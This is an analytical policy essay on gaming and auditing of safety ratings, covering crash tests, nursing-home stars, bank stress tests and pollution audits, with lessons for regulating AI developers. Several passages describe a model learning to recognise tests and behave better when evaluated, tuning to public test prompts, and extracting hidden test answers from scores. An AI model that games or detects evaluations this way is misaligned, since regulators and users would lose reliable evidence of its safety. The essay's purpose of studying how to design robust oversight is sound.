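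Better ratings do seem to mean fewer deaths. In frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of vehicles with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after IIHS researchers allowed for differences such as the driver's age and the vehicle's weight. The evidence for the passenger-side test is thinner. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that by 2024 improvements on the driver's-side test had saved about 3,600 lives and improvements on the passenger-side test about 185. The passenger-side figure is lower partly because that test is newer and the seat is often empty. But a good passenger-side rating also cut the death rate among people wearing seat belts by only 3%, compared with 20% for the driver's-side test. These 2026 figures are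 IIHS's estimates of its own programme, and they don't adjust for who was driving.

The same pattern then appeared in the back seat. In 2022 IIHS added a rear dummy to its older 40% test. *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (IIHS, 2022) reports that all 15 small SUVs tested were rated good under the old version, but only two were rated good under the new one and nine were rated poor. Manufacturers had put advanced belts and airbags in the front, where the dummy sat. In vehicles from 2007 onwards, belted occupants were 46% more likely to die in the back seat than in the front. Each new test had worked, but a rater that relies on deaths to identify the next gap will always test for it some years late.

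### Five stars for nursing homes

The American rating of nursing homes is a true composite score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, has published it since 2008. A home gets one to five stars for each of three components: health inspections, staffing, and quality measures such as the share of residents who have a serious fall (CMS, *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare*, 2025).

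CMS calculates a nursing home's overall rating by starting with its inspection stars. It adds one star if the home has five stars for staffing and another if it has five for quality measures, and it subtracts one for each of these components that has only one star. A home with three inspection stars can therefore reach five overall if it has five stars on both other components, which is another way for high scores to compensate for a lower one.

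For most of the rating's first decade, the homes themselves reported nearly all the data behind those two components. By early 2015 roughly four in five homes had four or five stars for quality measures, and CMS raised the thresholds to bring the share down to about half. Inspection stars had not risen in the same way, but they can't all rise because CMS awards them on a curve. Within each state, the best 10% of homes get five stars and the worst 20% get one. The contrast alone therefore doesn't show whether homes had improved their care or only their reports.

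Payroll records were more revealing. Nursing homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before their annual inspection. Since 2016 they have had to submit the hours worked on every day of the year, using records that auditors can check against wages, and in April 2018 CMS began using these records for the staffing stars. Kaiser Health News calculated that seven in ten homes had lower reported staffing under the new method, and that the average fell by 12%. Some of the old figures may have been accurate for the days they covered, since the health economists Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski found in 2019 that staffing rose around inspections and dropped afterwards.

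### The falls that homes left out

Nursing homes still report falls themselves. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, published in 2025 by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared their reports with hospital bills to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Over one year, homes failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury.

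The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report serious falls. Suppose one home has six serious falls and reports three, while another of the same size has four and reports them all. Families comparing the reported numbers will choose the first home, even though it had more serious falls.

The inspector general did not establish why homes left the falls out, and carelessness could explain many cases. The star ratings are also less distorted than the headline figure suggests, because they use only the fall rate for long-stay residents. Homes failed to report 27% of these falls among residents who stayed more than 100 days, compared with 54% among those with shorter stays. Even 27% is enough to change the order of many closely ranked homes.

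CMS has already made the better repair to one measure, the share of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs. Homes have sometimes used these drugs to keep residents quiet. The count excluded residents with schizophrenia, and some homes recorded that diagnosis too freely. CMS began auditing the diagnoses in 2023 and lowering the ratings of homes that got them wrong. In January 2026 it started checking homes' reports of both drugs and diagnoses against insurance claims, and the national rate rose from 14.64% to 16.98%. Concealment doesn't explain the whole increase, because the old measure only covered drugs given in a seven-day window.

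CMS has also agreed in principle to improve the data on falls, and it plans to audit a sample of nursing homes' records. But the HHS OIG page still lists both of OIG's recommendations as open, with the next update due in January 2027.

Star ratings still give families some useful information. A companion study by the inspector general used hospital bills to count falls, so homes could not improve their results by failing to report them. It found significantly higher rates of serious falls in homes with fewer stars, according to the law firm AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*. Homes with fewer nurses also had more falls, and since staffing is part of the rating, it may account for much of the link between stars and falls.

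### Rewarding five stars with a lighter inspection

Inspections are the part of the rating that nursing homes find hardest to influence, but CMS does not have enough of them. Congress has not raised the inspection budget since 2015, while complaint investigations have increased by more than 20%. Some ratings still depended on inspections more than 45 months old. In July 2025, CMS dropped the oldest of the three inspections it used and gave about three-quarters of the weight to the past year's findings. These changes altered the inspection rating of about one home in five.

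CMS also raises the thresholds for its quality measures every six months, by half of the average improvement in scores. If the average score rises by 20 points, each threshold rises by 10. The policy dates from 2019, according to the nursing home association LeadingAge, and the latest increase came in July 2026. This keeps the stars from drifting upwards, but the thresholds rise whether the improvements are real or invented, so an honest home whose care stays the same may lose a star because others have exaggerated.

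In September 2026 CMS began using the rating to decide how closely to inspect homes. CMS (2026) announced that about 12% of homes initially qualify for a lighter inspection and a special mark on the public website, for which they need five stars overall, among other conditions. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing home clinicians, the lighter inspection covers a smaller sample of residents and takes roughly half the time.

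This saves inspectors for the homes that need them most, but it also gives homes another reason to want five stars and weakens the check that relies least on their own figures. As safeguards, CMS requires a qualifying home to have submitted accurate data, had no recent citation for harming a resident, and kept the same owner. Its inspection score must also be in the better half of its state, which is not very demanding. A home at the 45th percentile has three inspection stars and could qualify with five stars for staffing and five for quality measures. CMS can send a full team to any of these homes if it has concerns, but it would learn more if it also sent full teams to a few at random.

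### Matching the repair to the fault

IIHS changed the test, CMS changed the source of some of its data, and European governments began to check cars in use. Each change addressed one problem and would have done little to fix the others. A second laboratory schedule would not have stopped Volkswagen, which could have programmed its cars to recognise it as easily as the first. Having someone else report the RAV4's driver's-side result would not have helped its passengers, because the result was already correct. Adding more quality measures would not have made nursing homes report residents' falls.

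An AI regulator needs all three. If Larkfield's refusal test leaves out software tools, the regulator should add them. If Larkfield counts its own incidents, an auditor should compare the count with records that someone else keeps, such as complaints from business customers. If Larkfield's model might behave better in a test than in use, testing it through ordinary customer accounts is the closest equivalent to driving a car on the road.

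AI differs from these cases in several ways, most of which make the regulator's job harder. A Volkswagen engineer had to write the code that recognised a test, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could ask who had approved it. An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, so there may be no code for investigators to find and nobody to blame.

A car's weak passenger side mattered only in the crashes that happened to strike it, usually a minority. But attackers look for an AI model's weaknesses, so a weakness that a safety test misses can do far more damage than you would expect from how often it comes up in ordinary use.

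AI models also change faster than cars. A car built in 2013 was still much the same when the researchers' report came out in 2014, and Volkswagen needed years to recall and repair its diesels. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every customer overnight. It can replace a tested model just as quickly, so it would be impractical for an AI auditor to wait 16 months for an explanation or the five years that the ECB's review took.

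The West Virginia researchers could measure NOx directly, in grams, and the inspector general could rely on hospitals, which record broken hips for their own purposes, such as billing. Regulators have no comparable way to measure how dangerous a model is. When a chatbot helps a criminal, there is usually no bill to document it, and the only record may be on the developer's servers.

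## Should the tests and the scoring formula be public?

Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise the laboratory test because regulators had published the test's schedule of speeds. Carmakers strengthened the driver's side because they knew which side the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety would crash. Both cases suggest that a regulator should keep its AI tests secret, but secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to tell if a test is bad.

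The tasks in SWE-bench Pro were public, so any outsider could have found the broken ones. If a regulator had kept a similar test secret, developers would have continued to lose points for correct answers without being able to prove it. Publication is also fairer to developers that want to comply, because they can read the rule before they have to follow it.

A secret formula also makes it easier for a regulator to favour particular developers. For example, the weight given to biological weapons determined whether Model A or Model B ranked first. A regulator that set this weight in private, after seeing the component scores, could choose the winner without anyone outside knowing.

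One reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Larkfield could game the refusal test only because the regulator had published the requests. Some test questions about weapons or cyberattacks would also help an attacker who read them.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the argument for unpredictable tests to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. The paper also cites Bevan and Hood, who in 2004 recommended more randomness in assessing English hospitals because hospitals were gaming the published indicators.

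### When surprise works

Unannounced tests can also backfire. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests to police patrols that can cover only some roads. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter and speed everywhere.

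Suppose there are ten hazard areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it costs Larkfield $1 million to prepare its model properly for each. The regulator can test only three. Larkfield fails any tested area it hasn't prepared for and pays a penalty for each failure.

If the regulator announces which three areas it will test, Larkfield prepares those and ignores the other seven. If the regulator instead draws three at random after Larkfield has finished preparing, each area has a 30% chance of being tested. With a penalty of 5, the average penalty for leaving an area unprepared is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. That is more than the 1 it takes to prepare the area, so Larkfield prepares all ten. With a penalty of 3, the average is only 0.9, so Larkfield prepares none.

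A third option is to publish a list of eight areas and draw the three tests from it at random. Each area then has a 37.5% chance of being tested, so even a penalty of 3 has an expected value of 1.125.

| What the regulator does | Areas prepared if a failure costs 5 | Areas prepared if a failure costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the three areas | 3 | 3 |
| Draws three from all ten | 10 | 0 |
| Draws three from a published list of eight | 8 | 8 |

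A regulator with weak penalties therefore does best to reveal part of its plan, although the two areas it leaves off the list get no protection. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) reaches a related result for policing, where short periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy. Belgian traffic data support the theory.

Real penalties may well be too small for surprise testing to work. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If that were the most Larkfield could be fined for a failure, a 30% chance of being tested would justify spending only $300,000 on each area. The European maximum is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, which would justify spending up to $180 million. It also matters whether penalties add up across areas. A developer can lose a licence only once, however many areas it fails,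 and in this example the loss would have to exceed 10 before Larkfield prepared everything.

Lazear concludes that incentives have to be concentrated on people who find it hard to act, so a school should tell students who learn with difficulty exactly what the test requires. The same reasoning applies to hazards that are expensive to prepare for. Suppose preparing for biological weapons costs Larkfield 2 and each of the other nine areas still costs 1. With a penalty of 5 and three random tests, the expected penalty for skipping an area is 1.5, so Larkfield would prepare the nine and skip biological weapons. But if the regulator announced that it would always test biological weapons and draw the other two tests from the remaining nine areas, Larkfield would prepare all ten. Each of the nine would still have a 22% chance of being tested, so the expected penalty for skipping one would be about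 1.1, which is more than the cost of preparing it.

### Hiding the weights

A regulator could publish its tests but hide how much each one counts. Ederer and colleagues analyse this approach by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of paying a worker for several tasks. In their version, the employer wants two tasks done, but only the worker knows which is easier for him. They prove that no published linear pay scheme can get every type of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if workers can choose among several such schemes.

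Their remedy is to toss a coin between two schemes that favour different tasks, without telling the worker which one will apply. Suppose Larkfield has ten units of effort to divide between improving refusals, which it finds slightly easier, and monitoring its agents. Each unit earns one point before weighting. If both components have a published weight of 50%, Larkfield scores 5 however it divides the work, so it puts everything into refusals. If a coin decides whether the weights are 80% and 20% or the reverse, that plan will score either 8 or 2. An even split always scores 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will move towards it.

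An unpublished scheme works only because it makes the worker bear risk, and he will want more pay for that. Ederer and colleagues show that a published scheme is better if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, if he has no private knowledge of which task is easier, or if the employer doesn't much need the two tasks to be balanced. A safety regulator probably does need balance and seldom knows what developers find easy. It is harder to say whether a large developer is risk-averse enough.

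A pass mark can make secret weights encourage gambling on one component, which they were meant to discourage. If Larkfield needs 6 points for a licence, an even split always fails, but putting everything into one component passes half of the time.

People do game public weights. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median admission score, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate, because a magazine's published formula counted both. Hiding the exact weights might not have helped much, though, because a school that can easily raise its employment rate will do so as long as it expects the rate to affect its score.

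### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The longest-running dispute over such secrecy concerns the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Every year the Fed estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the result determines part of the capital that the bank must hold. The Fed writes a scenario describing the recession and uses models to estimate the losses. For years it disclosed only part of how the models worked.

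In a 2019 notice, the Federal Reserve said that disclosing more about its stress test could make the test more credible by letting the public judge whether the models were sound. But some of the people it consulted warned that too much disclosure would let banks reverse-engineer the test. Suppose that two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a severe recession, but the Fed's model predicts 8% for one and 5% for the other. A bank that knows this can move $100 billion from the first kind to the second, which cuts its predicted loss by $3 billion without changing its real risk.

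From 2019, the Fed published significantly more about its models, while trying to keep its ability to test banks independently. The GAO (2024), which audits the American government for Congress, interviewed representatives of 12 banks. They generally welcomed recent changes to the tests, but some wanted more information. Fed officials replied that they had to balance openness against the risk of making the tests less effective.

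On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on major changes to its stress tests, citing the "evolving legal landscape". The next day the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued. They argued that the law required the Fed to seek public comment on its models and scenarios before using them to set capital requirements. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

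In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and inviting comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. A Fed governor argued that this would give people confidence that the test was fair, and that their comments would improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025). That is plausible, but the comments are likely to be one-sided, because a bank has good reason to report an error that raises its predicted losses and to keep quiet about one that lowers them.

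In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios much like those it had proposed, and froze banks' stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that the next ones could reflect public comments on the models. The Board approved the permanent rules six to one on 30 September (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements, with little change to the total.

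Michael Barr dissented. He warned that the rule would significantly weaken the test and that the Fed would come to rely on a result that lacked credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. As of December 2026, it is too early to know whether he is right, because the Fed will first use the new models in 2027.

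Under the final rules, the Fed will test banks with large trading operations against two hypothetical market shocks each year instead of one, and will count whichever causes the bigger loss. This may limit gaming, because a bank that has arranged its trades to survive one shock may still do badly in the other.

Secrecy can also discourage useful work. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that when a regulator keeps its stress-test model secret, banks may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing. Larkfield might likewise withdraw a useful assistant for vaccine researchers because it couldn't tell whether a hidden test would count the answers as dangerous. In the paper's theory, the regulator can solve this by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks are keen on risk or if a shortage of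 capital does little damage. The second condition would seldom hold for the worst AI hazards, which is a reason to be more careful about disclosing tests for those hazards than, say, tests for bad financial advice.

### How a hidden test wears out

AILuminate, the chatbot test from MLCommons, is partly public and partly secret. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, at random from the same pool. Developers can use the practice set to find problems. A tenth of it is freely available, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons uses the official set for grading and keeps it confidential.

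Because the practice and official sets are drawn from one pool, an auditor can check for tuning by comparing a model's results on them. A model that has learned general caution should do about equally well on both. If its true rate of bad responses is 1%, the two results will rarely differ by more than a quarter of a percentage point by chance. A model that gives bad responses to 0.3% of the practice prompts and 1% of the official ones has almost certainly been tuned to the practice prompts. For this reason, MLCommons asks developers not to train on them.

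The check fails if the official prompts leak, which can happen whenever the tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers. An auditor could prevent this by running the model on a computer that the developer can't monitor, but the developer would then have to trust the auditor with the model's weights.

A developer that never sees a test's questions can still learn the answers from its scores. Suppose a test asks whether each of 1,000 hidden requests is dangerous, and reports only the total number of correct answers. The developer submits 100 sheets of random yes-or-no answers. By luck, some score slightly above 500 and some slightly below. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will get about 60% right. With 1,000 sheets it will get about 79% right, without the developer learning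 to tell dangerous requests from safe ones.

Few developers would do anything so crude, but a team acting in good faith learns the test in much the same way if it tries hundreds of small changes and keeps those that raise the hidden score.

In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) devised a way to slow how quickly developers learn about a hidden test from their scores. The tester compares the developer's result on its own practice data with its result on the hidden test. If the two are close, the tester reports only the practice result, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden questions. If they are far apart, the tester reports the hidden result with a small random error added. With a tolerance of about two points, a developer that scored 91 in practice and 90 on the hidden test would be told 91, while one that scored 97 and 84 would be told roughly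 84. They proved that a tester can answer a very large number of queries this way, but the test needs new questions once a limited number of those queries have exposed a gap.

AILuminate limits how much developers can learn from each official test. They see their model's grades, overall and for each hazard, but not which prompts it failed. Most small changes to a model would leave its grades the same, so a developer learns little from one attempt. The practice test may reveal more. According to MLCommons, the online version uses the same secret evaluator as the official test, and developers can see how the evaluator classified individual prompts. With enough attempts, a developer could find out what kinds of dangerous answer the evaluator tends to miss.

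Every hidden test eventually needs renewing. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, and it watches for signs that models have been tuned to the old ones.

But new prompts make scores harder to compare over time. If Larkfield's rate rises from 1% to 1.3% after a change of prompts, its model may have got worse or the prompts may be harder. Running an unchanged model on both sets of prompts helps show which. AILuminate's grades partly correct for changes in difficulty because they compare each chatbot with a reference system. If the new prompts raise both rates by 30%, the grade stays the same.

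### A public formula with secret questions

As a compromise, regulators could publish the hazard areas, the standard for judging answers, the weights and the minimum scores, but keep the individual questions secret and change them regularly. Developers would know what they had to achieve, anyone could check the arithmetic, and models could not pass by memorising answers.

Keeping the weights public seems right. Secret weights lead a developer to balance its effort only under fairly narrow conditions, and they would stop outsiders from noticing a formula that favoured one company. Setting a minimum score for each component is a more direct way to stop a developer from neglecting a hazard, and it works even when the minimums are public.

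A regulator could have Larkfield deposit a hash of its model's weights, and a record of its filters and instructions, before drawing the areas to test, so that Larkfield could not adjust the model to the draw. The regulator could publish each set of questions after retiring it, leaving out any that would help an attacker. Outsiders would then find any errors, though late, and the regulator would know in advance that they were going to look.

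Developers also need a way to appeal. MLCommons offers to look into large discrepancies between practice and official grades, which may be enough for a voluntary test but not for one that could keep a product off the market. An independent expert could read the disputed prompts in confidence. Or the regulator could show the developer the prompts its chatbot failed and then retire them. If a chatbot failed 1% of 12,000 prompts, the regulator would retire 120, though these might be some of the most revealing ones.

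Practice questions show developers, and the models they train, what the official questions look like, so a model could learn to recognise the test by its style even if every official question was new to it. Varying the style of the official questions would help, but it would make it harder to draw both sets from a single pool.

The compromise also doesn't address Larkfield's other product. Larkfield needed only the published definition of the model, not the test questions, to move its software tools out of the public model. Keeping that definition secret would be unfair and probably unlawful, so the regulator has to write it broadly and send in auditors who can examine what falls outside it.

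## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

If Larkfield hires its own auditor, the auditor has a financial reason not to look too hard for the separate product. Suppose the auditor makes $200,000 in profit on each yearly audit. If it overlooks the product, it may keep Larkfield as a client for ten years and make $2 million. If it reports the product, Larkfield may hire someone else next year, and other developers may hear that the auditor is difficult. Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but that doesn't stop Larkfield from changing auditors.

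### Bonds and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could show the same deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

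Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of those downgrades, but there is also evidence that the conflict of interest mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

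In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some of these deals. Congress settled for a study of the idea, and regulators never adopted it.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a private body to certify PIP's quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the implants or the business records. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing. TÜV said PIP had deceived it, and French and German courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. European law now requires at least one unannounced visit every five years, but manufacturers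 still choose and pay the certifier.

### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on how to remove the conflict comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to commission yearly audits. An auditor measures a plant's air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the state's pollution board.

The Gujarat High Court built safeguards into the audit system it created. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

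Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly put 233 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
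- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of these plants to find out how honest those auditors were.

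| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious or a narrow pass was easiest to write down.

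In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the new rules didn't work by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the difference at 28%. Its exact size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it.

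Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate audits seem to have changed the behaviour of the plants that risked a serious penalty.

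### Why the parts work together

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test the changes one at a time.

The changes also depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still make up the readings. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some back-checks. And if the board assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, an honest auditor would lose money on many visits.

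Two findings give limited evidence about individual parts of the new rules. Auditors' pollution readings under these rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. At plants under the old rules, audit firms also became more accurate soon after a back-check of one of their clients. Both findings suggest that auditors respond to checks on their accuracy, but neither comes from a randomised comparison, so something else could have caused the changes.

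Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the experiment, reports that the board approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. Software then began assigning auditors at random, and plants had to pay them a fixed fee. But as of 2019 the board had not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials checked the audit reports themselves. The experiment doesn't show whether this cheaper version works, and it lacks the back-checks that would reveal whether auditors had gone back to inventing readings.

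### Pressure on the scorer

Honest component results won't help if someone pressures the people who combine them. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments, which were also the Bank's shareholders, cared about their rank, and some paid the Bank for advice on reforms that would improve it.

The law firm WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that the World Bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition of the Doing Business index. The Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital at the time. Staff changed some inputs, and China came 78th instead of 85th. The Bank ended the index the same month the report came out. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings, and the board of the International Monetary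 Fund, which she headed by then, kept her in post.

Because the staff had changed the inputs, an outsider who applied the public scoring method would have got the published rank. To catch such changes, an auditor needs a dated record of every input and the reason for each late revision. An investigator can sometimes deliver bad news to the client that chose and paid it, as WilmerHale did to the Bank. But a one-off investigation is probably easier to do honestly than an audit that the investigator hopes to repeat every year.

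### Who pays for AI evaluations?

Developers still do most of the published testing of frontier models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of the rest.

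METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

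Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A long ban on all audit work would shrink a field that already has too few people. A narrower rule could bar a former Anthropic employee from auditing Anthropic for two years but let them audit OpenAI immediately. This rule wouldn't cover marriages and friendships, which the auditor would have to disclose case by case.

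An auditor's independence also depends on what it may publish. Under the agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports on its four-month assessment of OpenAI. OpenAI, like Anthropic, can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publicly report the refusal. The restriction on what employees say protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it may also keep out a true account that no document supports.

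### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do such audits, though the proposal would put those organisations under supervision too.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. It decides who may audit listed American companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests such a rule would not have been enough, since plants there already had to change audit firms after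 three years.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A common pool, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, which repeated a fifth of the readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A lottery | The plant, at a fixed rate | Officials who read the reports (as of 2019) |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
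| California | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state keeps a register of auditors |

A state that combined Illinois's compulsory audits with California's register of auditors would have part of the Gujarat design. It would still need to assign auditors by lottery, pay them from a common pool and back-check their work.

Back-checks would have to work differently for AI because there are so few developers. If a regulator repeated one audit in five at random, an auditor with a single client would have a 33% chance of going five years without a check. The regulator would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit.

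It would also have to allow for chance. If two honest auditors each send the same model 1,000 new requests and its true refusal rate is 90%, their results will usually differ by less than 2.6 percentage points. A gap of nine points, like the one between Larkfield's results on published and new requests, would need an explanation other than chance.

Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier. The Gujarat colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment as the auditors, but AI auditors have no equivalent equipment. If they earn a bonus for matching a second auditor's result, they will be inclined to run only the standard tests. An auditor who spends a week on an unusual line of attack and finds something new would look inaccurate. A regulator could limit the bonus to tests with a clear right answer and pay separately for confirmed discoveries.

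### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor would depend on the developer's staff even if the developer neither chose nor paid the auditor. On 8 October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for firing them the week before. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR.

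Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

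OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including to keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

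OpenAI did not describe the alleged breaches in enough detail for outsiders to judge who was right. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR, but in November it included METR in its new assessment programme.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor, and neither a lottery nor a back-check would fix that. A regulator could require the developer and the auditor to agree in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may share and with whom. If the developer later fired one of the auditor's contacts, an independent person could read the evidence in confidence. This would protect employees who had followed the rules and help a developer that had a good reason to fire someone.

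### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a model change or new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

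Companies may still have acted on some of those 86% of findings. A developer may fix a flaw without crediting the evaluator, or without announcing the fix at all, possibly for good security reasons. But an outsider can't tell an unannounced repair from no repair, and neither can a scorer who has to decide whether a component has improved.

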